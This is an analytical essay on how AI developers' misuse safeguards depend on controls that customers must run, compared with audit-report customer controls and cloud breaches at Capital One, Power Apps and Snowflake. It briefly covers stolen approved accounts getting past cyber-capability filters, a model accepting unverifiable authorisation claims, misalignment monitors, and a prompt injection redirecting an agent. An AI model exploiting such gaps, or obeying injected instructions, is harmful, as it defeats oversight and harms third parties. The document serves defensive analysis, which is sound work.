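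OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. Before the launch, it said it planned to offer the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, and then more widely through Daybreak Blue. The jump from 2.4% to 92% on proof-of-concept exploit tasks indicates how much approval expands what users can do with the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either attackers or defenders when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two employees of the same company could therefore get different answers to the same question, depending on their accounts.

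A security team that applies for the most restricted model may find a less restricted one better for some of its work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the Daybreak Blue model at that time, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model offered under the more restricted Daybreak Red. The specialist did better on one benchmark because of its extra training. It did worse than Sol on an internal test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

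### What approval leaves to the customer

Vetting shifts responsibility for preventing misuse toward the customer, because safety then depends much more on how well the customer secures its accounts. If someone steals the password to an ordinary account, the developer's classifier still restricts access to the dangerous capability. The developer relaxes that protection for approved accounts because it trusts the customer, so anyone who steals an approved account's password gets the same relaxed restrictions.

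Checking the organisation is not enough, because honest users can still lose control of their logins. Suppose a developer approves 500 honest security teams with 40 users each, and one in 1,000 of those 20,000 users loses control of a login during a year. Twenty outsiders then obtain the more permissive model. The customer can reduce this number by requiring a physical security key to log in, removing the accounts of people who leave, and keeping its software's access keys out of shared files. The developer can help by accepting requests only from agreed internet addresses, as OpenAI does for its GPT-6 Cyber model. A stolen password is then of little use unless the thief can also get inside the customer's network.

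Restricted access failed in April 2026, when unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had not released to the public. A claim that only vetted organisations can use a model therefore needs evidence that everyone who holds or handles access keeps it secure, as well as evidence of careful vetting.

Even an approved user can attack a system without permission. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to test its patient portal during the first two weeks of March, and the firm has approved access to a model that can write exploits. A request for an exploit against the portal is legitimate on 3 March, but the same request from the same employee on 20 March may be a crime. The employee may also commit a crime on 3 March by mistyping an address and attacking a different hospital. In each case, the model's developer can see the account and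 the code, but it hasn't seen the contract that specifies which system the firm may test and when.

The model cannot confirm that a target is authorised by asking the user, who can claim to have the hospital's permission without proving it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. The security firm would therefore do better to list the permitted systems and dates in the agent's instructions than to let the model judge whether a target sounds authorised.

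Written instructions can still fail, so the firm's own software should also block connections to any address that the hospital has not agreed to, and end the permission when the contract ends. If an employee returned to the portal on 20 March, the tools would then no longer connect, whatever the model writes.

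## How audit reports list the controls customers must run

Accountants dealt with a similar problem long before companies sold access to AI models. A payroll firm can pay a customer's staff correctly only if the customer reports the right hours, so the firm's own controls cannot guarantee correct pay. When an auditor examines the firm, the firm lists the controls it assumes its customers run, and the auditor makes the conclusion conditional on customers running them.

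### Who commissions a report and who relies on it

The service provider commissions the report. The provider's managers write a description of the service and its controls, and sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls suitable. An independent accountant, called the service auditor, then examines the controls and signs an opinion. The provider's customers read the report, and so do the auditors who check those customers' accounts.

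A shared report means these auditors don't each have to test the same provider. *DOD Financial Management* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that eight service providers inside the US Department of Defense had about 85 customers and went through 27 such examinations in fiscal year 2024. Without the shared reports, a payroll office might have to show the same records to dozens of auditors.

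The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created the two main US reports, System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 and SOC 2.

| Report | Subject | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that could affect customers' financial statements | Customers and the auditors of their accounts |
| SOC 2 | Controls over one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Customers, and others such as regulators and business partners |
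| ISAE 3402 | The same subject as SOC 1, under an international standard | Customers and the auditors of their accounts |

SOC 2 is the newer of the US reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), the AICPA created it as a separate report because customers had often asked for reports on matters such as privacy under a standard that covered only financial reporting. ISAE 3402 is also limited to financial reporting, so it corresponds only to SOC 1. Auditors who report internationally on other subjects use a more general standard, ISAE 3000.

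In a SOC 1 report, the provider usually writes its own control objectives, which state what each group of controls should achieve. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor measures the controls against the AICPA's criteria for whichever of the five subjects the provider chose to include.

All these reports come in two types. For a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, such as a year. For example, an auditor writing a type 1 report dated 30 June could approve a provider's procedure for closing old accounts without checking whether anyone had followed it in March.

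*AS 2601*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, allows a customer's auditor to use a type 1 report to understand the provider's controls, but not as evidence that they worked. The PCAOB also warns that auditors may have less reason to rely on a type 2 test if it covers a short period or was done long ago.

### Which customer controls belong on the list

A complementary user entity control (CUEC) is a control that the provider assumes its customers, or "user entities", will run. Under ISAE 3402, the provider must identify such a control in its description if the stated objectives cannot be achieved without it. *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard, contains this definition. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, applies the same test in its rules for customers' auditors.

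One way to apply the test is to suppose the provider does its own job perfectly and the customer does nothing. If the provider would still meet its objective, the customer's control does not belong on the list.

Providers usually share these reports only with customers and their auditors, but the US Treasury has published one in full. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's Description of its Administrative Resource Center* (2025) contains a SOC 1 type 2 report by the accounting firm KPMG. The Administrative Resource Center (ARC) does accounting, purchasing and personnel work for other federal agencies. KPMG examined ARC's controls for the year ending June 2025.

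ARC has 22 control objectives and lists customer controls under 15 of them. The 15 include system access, because ARC may not know that someone at a customer agency has resigned until that agency tells it. ARC lists no customer controls for backups or for the physical security of its data centre, because it can handle both without a customer's help.

Customers also have general responsibilities that the auditor's conclusion doesn't depend on. For example, an agency should train its staff to use ARC's software, but ARC can keep intruders out even if the agency doesn't. If a provider lists these responsibilities too, customers will find it harder to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

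Some entries are hard to classify. ARC expects customers to compare their actual spending with their budgets, which any well-run agency would do anyway. But the comparison might also reveal a transaction that ARC recorded wrongly, so it could be necessary for meeting an objective about accurate records.

Whether a control is necessary also depends on how ambitious the objective is. ARC's objective for system access is to protect its systems from unauthorised access, in line with its own policies. If it had promised only to close accounts within two business days of a request, it could have met that objective without any customer reporting a departure. Reporting departures would then not have been on the list of customer controls, but the promise would have been much less useful to customers. The PCAOB guards against this by requiring the service auditor to be satisfied that objectives the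 provider sets for itself are reasonable and consistent with its contracts.

### Controls at the provider's own suppliers

ARC also depends on suppliers to deliver its service. Oracle hosts its accounting software, and SAP Concur runs its travel system. The standards call these suppliers subservice organisations and treat their controls separately from customers' controls. A provider can usually choose its suppliers and monitor their work, but it has much less say over how a customer runs its personnel office.

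A provider's report can cover suppliers in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the provider describes the supplier's relevant controls in the report, and the service auditor examines them. Under the carve-out method, the provider describes what the supplier does but leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. The auditor still examines the provider's monitoring of the supplier, which may include reading the supplier's audit report.

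ARC's report excludes its suppliers, so an agency that wants assurance about the whole service has to collect several reports. One excluded system is HRConnect, the Treasury's personnel system. The Treasury Office of Inspector General (2025) issued a separate report on it by another audit firm, Saggar & Rosenberg, covering the same 12 months.

A carve-out can leave customers with little detail about how a supplier's controls work. In the SOC 2 report of Fragment (2025), a software company, the auditor notes that the description covers the types of controls Fragment assumes its supplier has but does not disclose the actual controls.

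### What happens when an employee leaves

When someone with an account in ARC's Oracle accounting system resigns from a federal agency, the agency must send ARC a formal request to close the account. ARC removes the person's access within two business days of receiving the request. In its list of customer controls, ARC also tells agencies to "notify ARC timely regarding separating employees". That entry gives no number of days, whereas ARC's own deadline is specific enough to test.

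KPMG tested ARC's part by selecting some of the requests and checking that ARC had closed the accounts on time. It found no exceptions. This is good evidence of how ARC handles the requests it receives, but the test doesn't cover departures that nobody reported, because they generate no requests.

Suppose 40 people with Oracle accounts leave an agency during the year, but the agency reports only 36 of them to ARC. ARC closes all 36 accounts within two days. Even if KPMG checked every request, it would record a 100% success rate while four former employees still had open accounts.

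KPMG used a stronger test for HRConnect in the same report. It compared a list of people who had left the Fiscal Service, ARC's parent bureau, with a list of active users, which can reveal a departure that nobody reported. To run this test on outside agencies' Oracle accounts, KPMG would have needed personnel records from those agencies, and its examination did not cover their controls.

ARC has some protection against missing requests:

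| ARC's backstop | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic cut-off after 90 days without activity | The former employee never logs in | The former employee keeps logging in |
| A yearly list of users for each agency to check | The agency notices the name and replies | The agency does not reply, or approves the list without reading it |
| A login that needs a government ID card or an ID.me account | The person used the card, and the agency takes it back | The person used ID.me and still has that account |

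The yearly check of user lists is itself one of the customer controls that ARC lists. An agency whose personnel office forgets to report departures may well be careless about this check too, so the check gives less protection than it appears to. In the same way, correlated gaps among AI deployers can defeat safeguards meant to back each other up.

### The condition in the auditor's opinion

KPMG concluded without conditions that ARC's description was fair. It also concluded that ARC's controls were suitably designed to meet the objectives if customers and suppliers applied the controls ARC had assumed, and that ARC's controls worked well enough to meet the objectives if those assumed controls worked too. KPMG states that it did not evaluate the customers' controls.

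KPMG tested ARC's controls and concluded that they would achieve the objectives if the customers' and suppliers' controls also worked. It did not test the customers' or suppliers' controls. If an agency fails to report a departure, that agency's controls have not worked, and the former employee may still be able to get in. KPMG's opinion is still correct in that case because it was conditional on the customers' controls working.

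Readers can see ARC's failures much more easily than its customers' failures. ARC could not show a valid warrant, the authority to sign contracts, for one of the 30 people with the contracting officer role in its purchasing system. KPMG reported this exception and the size of the group even though it gave a clean overall opinion, meaning it had no reservations serious enough to change its conclusions. KPMG's tests of ARC's Oracle requests would not have detected customers failing to report one in 30 departures.

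Auditors of public companies use similar wording. If a provider's objectives depend on its customers, the PCAOB requires the service auditor's opinion to include the condition that "user organizations applied the controls contemplated in the design". In a type 2 report, the auditor must also say that it did not evaluate controls at individual customers.

SOC 2 reports contain the same kind of condition. Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, states in its report for the year to June 2025 that its customers' controls "are necessary, along with controls at Prog Leasing", to meet its commitments.

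### What the customer and its auditor have to do

ARC tells agencies that they can rely on the report only after evaluating whether they have the listed controls and whether those controls work. In practice, an agency has to match each listed control to one of its own procedures, which is known as mapping. For example, it might make one personnel manager responsible for telling ARC about each departing employee by that person's last working day, and keep a dated copy of each request. ARC gives no deadline, so the agency has to set its own.

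ARC also tells its customers' auditors to determine whether the agencies have established these controls. An agency's auditor could sample the personnel office's list of everyone who left during the year and compare each departure date with the date of the request and the date ARC closed the account. In the invented example, a check of all 40 departures would find the four open accounts.

A customer's auditor does not always have to test such controls. In the audits it regulates, the PCAOB lets the auditor assume instead that the controls are as weak as they could be and check more transactions directly. This takes more work, but may be sensible if the customer has never matched the listed controls to its own. An auditor who relies on the service auditor's report is still fully responsible for the opinion on the customer's accounts, and may not cite the report as part of the basis for that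 opinion.

Checking transactions directly can catch a false payment, but it might not reveal that a former employee had logged in and read confidential records. A customer that cares about privacy therefore needs to test the control even if its financial auditor does not.

### How the lists fail in practice

ARC wrote one list of more than 50 entries for all its customers. Some entries concern services that a particular agency may not use, such as help with relocating employees, so each agency must work out which ones apply. Missing entries are harder to notice. KPMG cautions that the description meets the common needs of many customers and may leave out something that matters to one of them. An agency with an unusual arrangement could map every entry to its own controls and still lack one it needs.

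Vague entries also make the list harder to use. An agency that reports departures within a day and one that reports them at the end of each month might both claim to notify ARC in a timely way. ARC's wording would give an auditor little basis for finding the second agency at fault, even though a person it dismissed could keep access for weeks.

Defense Department officials told GAO that a customer's auditor may be unable to rely on a provider's report even when the opinion is clean. They said this happens mainly because customers have not designed and implemented controls to cover the CUECs. The department's providers can therefore pass their examinations without saving the customers' auditors much work.

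A reader can also assume that a clean opinion means nothing more needs checking. A guide for auditors from Fieldguide, an audit software vendor, describes a team that sees a clean opinion and marks the review complete. Months later, an inspector asks who confirmed that the customer had removed departed employees' access. KPMG's opinion on ARC states the condition, but a summary such as "the provider passed its audit" can easily leave it out.

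Another gap arises because ARC's audited year ends in June, while the federal government's financial year ends in September. Providers often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which managers say whether anything important has changed. Vavasour (2025), then the acting head of ARC, wrote that he knew of no changes up to the end of December 2024 that would seriously weaken the controls described in the most recent report. He also reminded customers to assess their own controls and said that the letter did not replace the audit report. The letter is a statement by ARC's management. KPMG did no new testing for it, and it does not cover an agency's own controls.

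### How often customers run the controls

The best evidence comes from the Defense Department, the only major US federal agency never to have received a clean opinion on its accounts. In fiscal year 2019, its auditor first reported its use of service providers as a material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough that a major error in the accounts could go unnoticed. According to GAO, the weakness arose partly because customers did not monitor their providers and did not design and implement complementary user entity controls (CUECs).

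In December 2024, 43% of the department's customers had a process for monitoring their providers. The department's comptroller expected the rest to have one by the end of fiscal year 2025. These figures don't show how many customers ran the controls, because an agency can have a written process for monitoring its payroll provider and still forget to report an employee's departure.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that providers did not consistently include all the relevant controls in their documents, and that the department had not made effective customer controls a priority. It also found that half of the department's SOC 1 reports had received clean opinions. The proportion of clean reports can therefore rise while customers' controls remain weak.

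A customer's failure can sometimes damage the provider's audit result. Officials at one provider told GAO that they had made accounting adjustments without proper support because customers could not supply the documents. They considered this one of the main reasons the provider could not get a clean opinion. The auditor could detect that failure because it left unsupported entries in the provider's records, but a customer who departs from a required control without reporting it may leave no trace in those records.

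The Department of Defense's *Agency Financial Report* (2025) lists service organisations among the 26 material weaknesses that remained at the end of the fiscal year, down from 28 at the start. The department's accounts are unusually troubled, so its record is a poor guide to how ordinary companies behave. But it shows that customers can go years without running listed controls, even when they belong to the same organisation as the provider and an auditor points out the problem.

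Evidence about private companies is thinner. Fieldguide reports that PCAOB inspectors repeatedly find auditors testing the wrong customer control or not checking whether the customer has implemented it, and that tasks such as removing former employees' access are missed most often. This is a vendor's account. In the PCAOB's 2021 and 2022 inspections, about 17% of the comment forms recording its findings cited too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of data and reports. That category covers much more than information from service providers, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often auditors neglect customer controls, let alone how often customers fail to run them.

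The reporting system does not produce an estimate of how many customers run the required controls, because a service auditor examines the provider and each customer's auditor examines a single customer. KPMG can identify the control that ARC needs from its customers, but its report does not include the number of customers that run it.

The Defense Department has begun to collect some of this information. Its comptroller now requires every customer to submit a summary of its CUECs twice a year, with the results of its own tests of whether they are well designed and work. Customers do these assessments themselves before their auditors start work, so a customer that is careless about its controls may also be careless in testing them. The department can require the assessments because the customers are part of it, whereas a commercial provider would need its customers to agree.

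## What cloud breaches show about controls left to customers

KPMG's report on ARC lists the controls that federal agencies have to run, but doesn't describe what happens when a customer neglects one. Cloud computing has examples of such failures, some of which courts, regulators and investigators have documented in detail. Companies have rented computers and storage from Amazon, Microsoft and others for about two decades.

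### Who secures what

Under the shared responsibility model, a cloud provider secures the service, and the customer secures its own settings, accounts and data. For a rented server, AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for the building, the hardware and the software that splits one machine among several customers. The customer updates the operating system, looks after its own applications and configures the firewall that AWS supplies.

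AWS warns that the division of security duties between it and its customers varies by service. A customer that rents a bare server has a lot to maintain, while one that buys a finished web application may only have to decide who can log in and what the public can see. A company that uses several services can therefore have a different set of duties for each.

The shared responsibility model resembles the lists of customer controls in audit reports, but it is looser. ARC's list connects each control to an objective, such as keeping former employees out of the accounting system. The shared responsibility model divides tasks between the provider and the customer without stating what they should achieve together, and no auditor's opinion depends on whether the customer does its part.

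A misconfiguration is a setting that the responsible party has left or made unsafe, with no flaw in the underlying product. The shared responsibility model makes customers responsible for most misconfigurations, even when the provider could have prevented the harm more easily.

### Capital One

Capital One, a US bank, began moving its computing to the cloud around 2015. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied personal information about millions of its customers and applicants. Prosecutors set out her method in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), and a jury convicted her the following year. It had four steps:

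1. She scanned servers rented by Amazon's customers for misconfigured web application firewalls, which are programs that screen the traffic to a website. The error she wanted let commands from outside reach the server and run there.
2. She sent commands that made the server hand over the credentials of a "role", an identity that software uses to reach other parts of the customer's cloud account.
3. She used the credentials to list the customer's buckets, the containers in which Amazon stores files.
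4. She copied data from them.

Thompson got in through a misconfigured firewall, and the role's permissions determined how much she could take. The credentials belonged to an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall), according to the FBI complaint quoted in Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach*. A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. If the bank had given the role narrower permissions, the same firewall error might have exposed very little.

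Capital One learned of the theft from a stranger, who emailed the bank on 17 July 2019 to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub, a site for sharing code. CRN's *10 Things To Know About The Ex-AWS Worker* reports that the GitHub file was dated 21 April and listed more than 700 folders or buckets, so the bank had apparently missed the intrusion for almost three months. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX, an association that collects data on operational risk.

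The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million, or about 75 cents per person affected. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud, and had then lacked adequate network security, protection against data loss and handling of alerts. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

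The OCC also found that Capital One's internal audit missed numerous weaknesses in the bank's cloud controls and did not report effectively to the board's audit committee on the ones it found. When internal audit raised certain concerns, the board failed to hold managers accountable for fixing them. As a large bank, Capital One had an audit department and a federal supervisor, far more oversight than most companies that build on an AI model will have.

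The bank was probably not unusually careless either. Morris (2019) reported in *Fortune* that the original indictment alleged attacks on more than 30 other businesses, government agencies and schools. If one person with a scanner could find dozens of vulnerable organisations, the error was common and an outsider could detect it. The excessive permissions were harder to see from outside. Amazon's systems held a record of them, but Amazon could not have recognised that they were too broad without knowing what the bank used the role for.

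The dispute over Amazon's part in the breach was about how easily an outsider could get the server's credentials. Software on an Amazon server could get the credentials for the server's role by sending one simple request to an internal address. An outsider could trick a misconfigured firewall into sending that request and passing back the response. In October 2019 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They argued that Amazon knew or should have known about this kind of attack, and that its competitors had already added protection against it.

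Amazon rejected the accusation. According to Business Insider's *Amazon's cloud was at the heart of the big Capital One hack*, it had said soon after the arrest that there was no evidence that anyone had compromised its underlying cloud services. Amazon's service worked as designed, and the bank had set up the firewall and the role. But that design also made the theft that followed the firewall mistake much larger than it needed to be.

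In November 2019 Amazon released a second version of the credential service, which required software to first obtain a token through a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The new version was optional at first, and the old one kept working unless the customer turned it off. The better defence against a customer's mistake therefore depended on the customer knowing about it and making the change.

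### Microsoft Power Apps

Thompson needed some technical skill to reach Capital One's files, but in 2021 anyone with a web browser could read personal records on hundreds of websites built with Microsoft's Power Apps portals, a product for making sites with little programming. The security company UpGuard found 38 million exposed records and notified 47 organisations. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) lists American Airlines, the state of Indiana, New York City and Microsoft itself among them.

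The exposure came from an easily missed interaction between two settings. A portal displayed data from database tables in lists, and a developer could turn on a feed that let other programs fetch a list. The tables had permissions that kept anonymous visitors out by default, but those permissions did not apply to a list unless the developer also switched on "Enable Table Permissions" on a different tab. If the developer turned on the feed but not that setting, the list was public. A developer who had carefully set a table's permissions could reasonably have believed that the data was private.

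Microsoft had documented this behaviour, and UpGuard accepted that the documentation was accurate. Public lists were also a legitimate feature. A health department running vaccinations would want people to see available appointments without logging in, but not to see who had booked one.

The documentation did not prevent the mistake. Several government bodies told UpGuard that their own security reviews had missed the problem. Microsoft's staff missed it too, and one Microsoft portal exposed the contact details of 332,000 people on the company's global payroll. If Microsoft's own employees did not act on its warning, the company had little reason to expect that a county health office would.

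Checking was easy for anyone who knew what to look for. UpGuard found the portals through search engines and by guessing their addresses, then added a short ending to each address to see which lists were available. Microsoft hosted every portal and could have done this more thoroughly. On 24 June 2021, UpGuard asked it to do so. Five days later Microsoft closed the case, saying the behaviour was "by design".

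UpGuard then contacted the affected organisations itself, which took weeks. It first wrote to New York's transport authority on 2 July, through a privacy complaint form. The authority's records, which included employees' vaccination dates, stayed public until about 16 July, by which time UpGuard had tried several offices and reached the right person through a mutual friend. Indiana acted within days, but it needed Microsoft's access logs, which customers could not access directly, to confirm that only UpGuard had downloaded its records on about 750,000 people.

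UpGuard sells security services, and Indiana accused it of looking for business, which UpGuard denied. UpGuard's central finding does not depend on its motives, because Indiana signed a declaration confirming that its data had been public. The 38 million figure counts records, and one person can appear in several, so the number of people affected may be smaller. Jercich reports in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records* that, according to a Microsoft representative, only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way. This is compatible with UpGuard's count, because a few hundred portals can hold many records.

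Microsoft later warned its government customers, released a tool that detects public lists, and made new portals enforce table permissions by default. UpGuard agreed with Microsoft that the problem was not strictly a software vulnerability, but argued that a provider should change a product when so many customers make the same mistake with it.

### Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts and copy data. Snowflake reported that the intrusions did not result from a vulnerability in its product, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Unauthorized user access to Snowflake customer accounts* (2024).

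Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the breaches with Snowflake. Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved logins from an infected computer. Some of the infections dated back to 2020. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had previously had credentials exposed.

Three customer controls would have made those passwords much less useful. The affected customers did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They had not changed the passwords, in many cases for up to four years. They also did not use network allow lists, which accept logins only from approved locations such as the company's office. The same accounts lacked all three controls, which were supposed to back each other up.

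By June 2024, Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected, TechTarget reported. In August 2026, Connor Moucka pleaded guilty to his part in a scheme that compromised at least 165 customers of a US software company, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. The department did not name the company, but Krebs on Security (2026) identified it as Snowflake. The conspirators stole data including bank details, passport numbers and social security numbers, and collected more than $2.5 million in ransom.

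Snowflake had nearly 10,000 customers at the time, so the thieves compromised fewer than 2% of them. Yet the Justice Department counts at least 100 million people among the compromised companies' own customers. The phone company AT&T alone could account for that minimum, since Moucka admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million of its customers. The percentage of Snowflake customers with adequate controls would have been a very poor predictor of the damage.

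Snowflake already offered and documented MFA, but users had to enrol themselves, so even a careful administrator had no simple way to require it of everyone. After the thefts, Snowflake added a policy that lets administrators do so. A customer might also have had no way to know that an employee or contractor had typed a password into an infected home computer. Snowflake, however, could see which logins used only a password. Its *Strong Authentication Hub* now shows customers who has logged in with only a password in the past 90 days.

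The hub also checks for people who log in through their employer's single sign-on system but still have an old Snowflake password without MFA. A thief who obtains that password can log in and register their own phone as the second factor. A company could truthfully report that all its staff use single sign-on and still have this weakness.

### What happened when providers changed the default

After these incidents, or in response to the broader problem, all three providers stopped leaving some security decisions to customers. Snowflake went furthest by deciding to make MFA compulsory, starting with new accounts. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* describes the remaining stages.

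| Planned date | What Snowflake requires |
|---|---|
| From October 2024 | MFA by default for people in newly created accounts |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | MFA for everyone who uses a password to log in to Snowflake's own web interface |
| May to July 2026 | MFA for all new users with passwords, whichever program they log in through, and no passwords for new software users |
| August to October 2026 | The same rules for all existing users |

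Because of the order of these stages, for most of 2026 an existing user could still connect through a separate analysis program with only a password, and so could anyone who had stolen that password.

Snowflake also delayed its block on password-only logins. It first promised the block by November 2025, later planned to finish in August 2026, and then extended this to October 2026 after customers complained about the complexity of the schedule. October 2026 is about 29 months after Snowflake disclosed the thefts. Administrators could extend the deadline past October for their own accounts, and the rules do not apply to trial accounts or "reader" accounts.

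Part of the delay was justified, because many companies connect software to Snowflake with a password, and software cannot type in a code from a phone. If Snowflake had imposed the rule overnight in June 2024, it would have broken thousands of these connections. Keboola runs a data service on top of Snowflake, and its *Snowflake Blocks All Password Authentication* warned customers that the final stage would reach them from 7 September 2026 and that older workspaces and connections still using passwords would stop working.

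Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the requirement has helped because they lack a starting figure to compare against. When Snowflake announced the plan to block passwords, it declined to say how many customers used MFA, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its scanners now collect the data it would need to publish that kind of figure. The requirement does address the method that the thieves used in 2024, since the affected accounts all lacked MFA.

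Amazon's best-known change of default was meant to stop companies from accidentally leaving storage buckets open to anyone on the internet, as they had for years. In November 2018 Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any other that would make a bucket public. Since April 2023 it has turned this setting on for every new bucket, however the customer creates it. A company that wants a public bucket, for example to host images for its website, now has to turn the setting off. Amazon did not apply the change to existing buckets, so one left open in 2017 could still be open today.

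The best way to measure the effect of the new default would be to compare buckets created shortly before April 2023 with those created shortly after. Amazon could do this from its own records, but outside researchers generally cannot see when someone else's bucket was created. The new default would not have protected Capital One, because Thompson had valid credentials for its buckets and did not need them to be public.

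The evidence on Power Apps is a little better, though still partial. UpGuard observed that several lists on government portals that had been public in June 2021 were no longer public by the end of July. This resulted from warnings to existing customers, since the new default applied only to new portals. Exposures also continued in Power Pages, the later name for the product. According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the security firm AppOmni found that customers had given anonymous visitors excessive permissions, in one case exposing data on more than 1.1 million employees of Britain's National Health Service. A safe default does much less for customers who change the setting without understanding it than for those who never look at it.

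### How common these failures are

Three famous cases cannot show how often customers get their settings wrong. Researchers have tried to measure this by searching the internet for open storage. They usually guess bucket names, check whether each bucket exists, and then test whether a stranger can list or read its contents.

The results depend heavily on which bucket names researchers guess. In *Stratosphere* (2021), Jack Cable and colleagues trained a system to learn how people name their buckets. They concluded that earlier studies had underestimated the problem by concentrating on simple names. They also found that vulnerable configurations had kept increasing, even though Amazon had offered its optional master switch since 2018. Their study predates the 2023 default, so it can't show whether the default worked.

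Scans of this kind also find buckets that are open on purpose, and a researcher often cannot tell a public photo archive from a leak without reading the files. The scans detect only what an outsider can see, so they would have missed the permissions on Capital One's firewall role and the lack of MFA on Snowflake customers' accounts.

Breach reports instead start with known incidents and count their causes. IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* reports attributed 19% of malicious breaches to cloud misconfiguration in 2020, and 11% of all breaches in 2023. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not show that misconfiguration became less common. Each year IBM studies several hundred breached organisations that agree to take part. Its main sample excludes breaches of more than about 100,000 records, such as Capital One's, which was about a thousand times that size.

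The share of breaches attributed to misconfiguration also depends on how a report classifies causes, so it can change a lot even when customers' behaviour doesn't. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) cites a 2025 Verizon report in which credential abuse was the most common route to unauthorised access. The Snowflake thefts would fall into that category, but someone could just as well classify them as misconfigurations, because the customers had not turned on MFA.

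The mix of attacks also changes. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. If attackers break in through such flaws more often, misconfiguration will account for a smaller share of breaches even if customers' settings have not improved.

A much larger figure, 99%, circulates in presentations and sales material as the share of cloud security failures that are the customer's fault. The research firm Gartner predicted in *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019) that this would be true through 2025. An earlier version of the forecast put the figure at 95% or more through 2022. Gartner did not arrive at either figure by counting breaches, although some people quote the 99% as a finding.

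The forecast would also be hard to test, because someone would have to decide what counts as the customer's fault. Under the shared responsibility model, Capital One, the Power Apps customers and the Snowflake customers were all at fault. Gartner could therefore be right about the 99% even though Microsoft could prevent many exposures by changing one default. The figure may well be a reasonable description of who was responsible for the controls, but it does not help a provider decide what to fix.

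No figure of this kind gives the proportion of customers that run a given control properly, which a developer of AI models would need. Breach reports leave out customers that had no breach, including those that were careless but lucky. A provider can measure the proportion for settings on its own servers, as Snowflake can with MFA, but others can use that figure only if the provider publishes it.

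### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Deployers of AI models face some of the same difficulties as cloud customers. They have to find the relevant warning in long documentation, and another setting can cancel a control they set up correctly. An OpenAI customer can turn on alerts for the misalignment monitor but choose an interface that does not allow automatic stops, much like the Power Apps developer who protected a table but left the list open. In both cases, the provider can see the problem from its own servers.

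Snowflake could make MFA compulsory because every login goes through Snowflake, and an AI developer can likewise refuse requests that arrive without a safety identifier. The cloud record is less encouraging for controls that the developer cannot check as easily, such as whether a customer's staff read their alerts or whether an agent runs in a sandbox on the customer's own computers. The closer comparison there is Capital One, which handled alerts poorly in a way that no Amazon setting could have fixed.

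The most important difference is who gets hurt. When a cloud customer exposes data, the harm falls mostly on the customer and the people whose data it holds. Capital One paid the penalty and reportedly spent more than $100 million on its response, so it had strong reasons to avoid a breach. If a deployer fails to keep out a banned user who then uses the model to help plan an attack, the victims may have no connection to the deployer. The deployer may never learn what happened, and nobody may be able to trace the attack to its product. The deployer therefore has less reason to spend money on the control.

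Cloud breaches can also harm outsiders. The records stolen from AT&T's account covered people on the other end of its customers' calls, who may never have chosen AT&T. Nor do cloud customers bear all the losses from their mistakes. The Justice Department put the companies' actual losses in the Snowflake case at more than $9.5 million, an average of roughly $58,000 per company, excluding the losses of the 100 million or more individuals affected. If companies neglected their controls when their own data was at stake, a developer should not expect them to do better when the likely victims are strangers.

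Attackers also have more choice when they misuse AI. A thief who wants Capital One's customer records has to get into Capital One's systems, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model can pick whichever deployer has the weakest controls. The Snowflake thefts fall in between, since the thieves took data from whichever accounts they could open, but each company's data was safe as long as its own account was secure.

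Cloud breaches therefore probably understate the problem for misuse, but they are a better guide to accidents and hijacked agents. If a prompt injection makes the accounting company's agent pay a fake invoice, the company and its client bear the loss, much as they would after a data breach, and a competitor's careful settings still protect that competitor.

Safe settings are also harder to define for AI than for cloud storage. A storage bucket of medical records should be private, so a provider that blocks public access by default inconveniences few people. An AI filter that blocks requests for exploits by default also stops defenders, so the developer has to make exceptions, as OpenAI does through Daybreak Blue.

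## Failures of assumed controls in AI deployments

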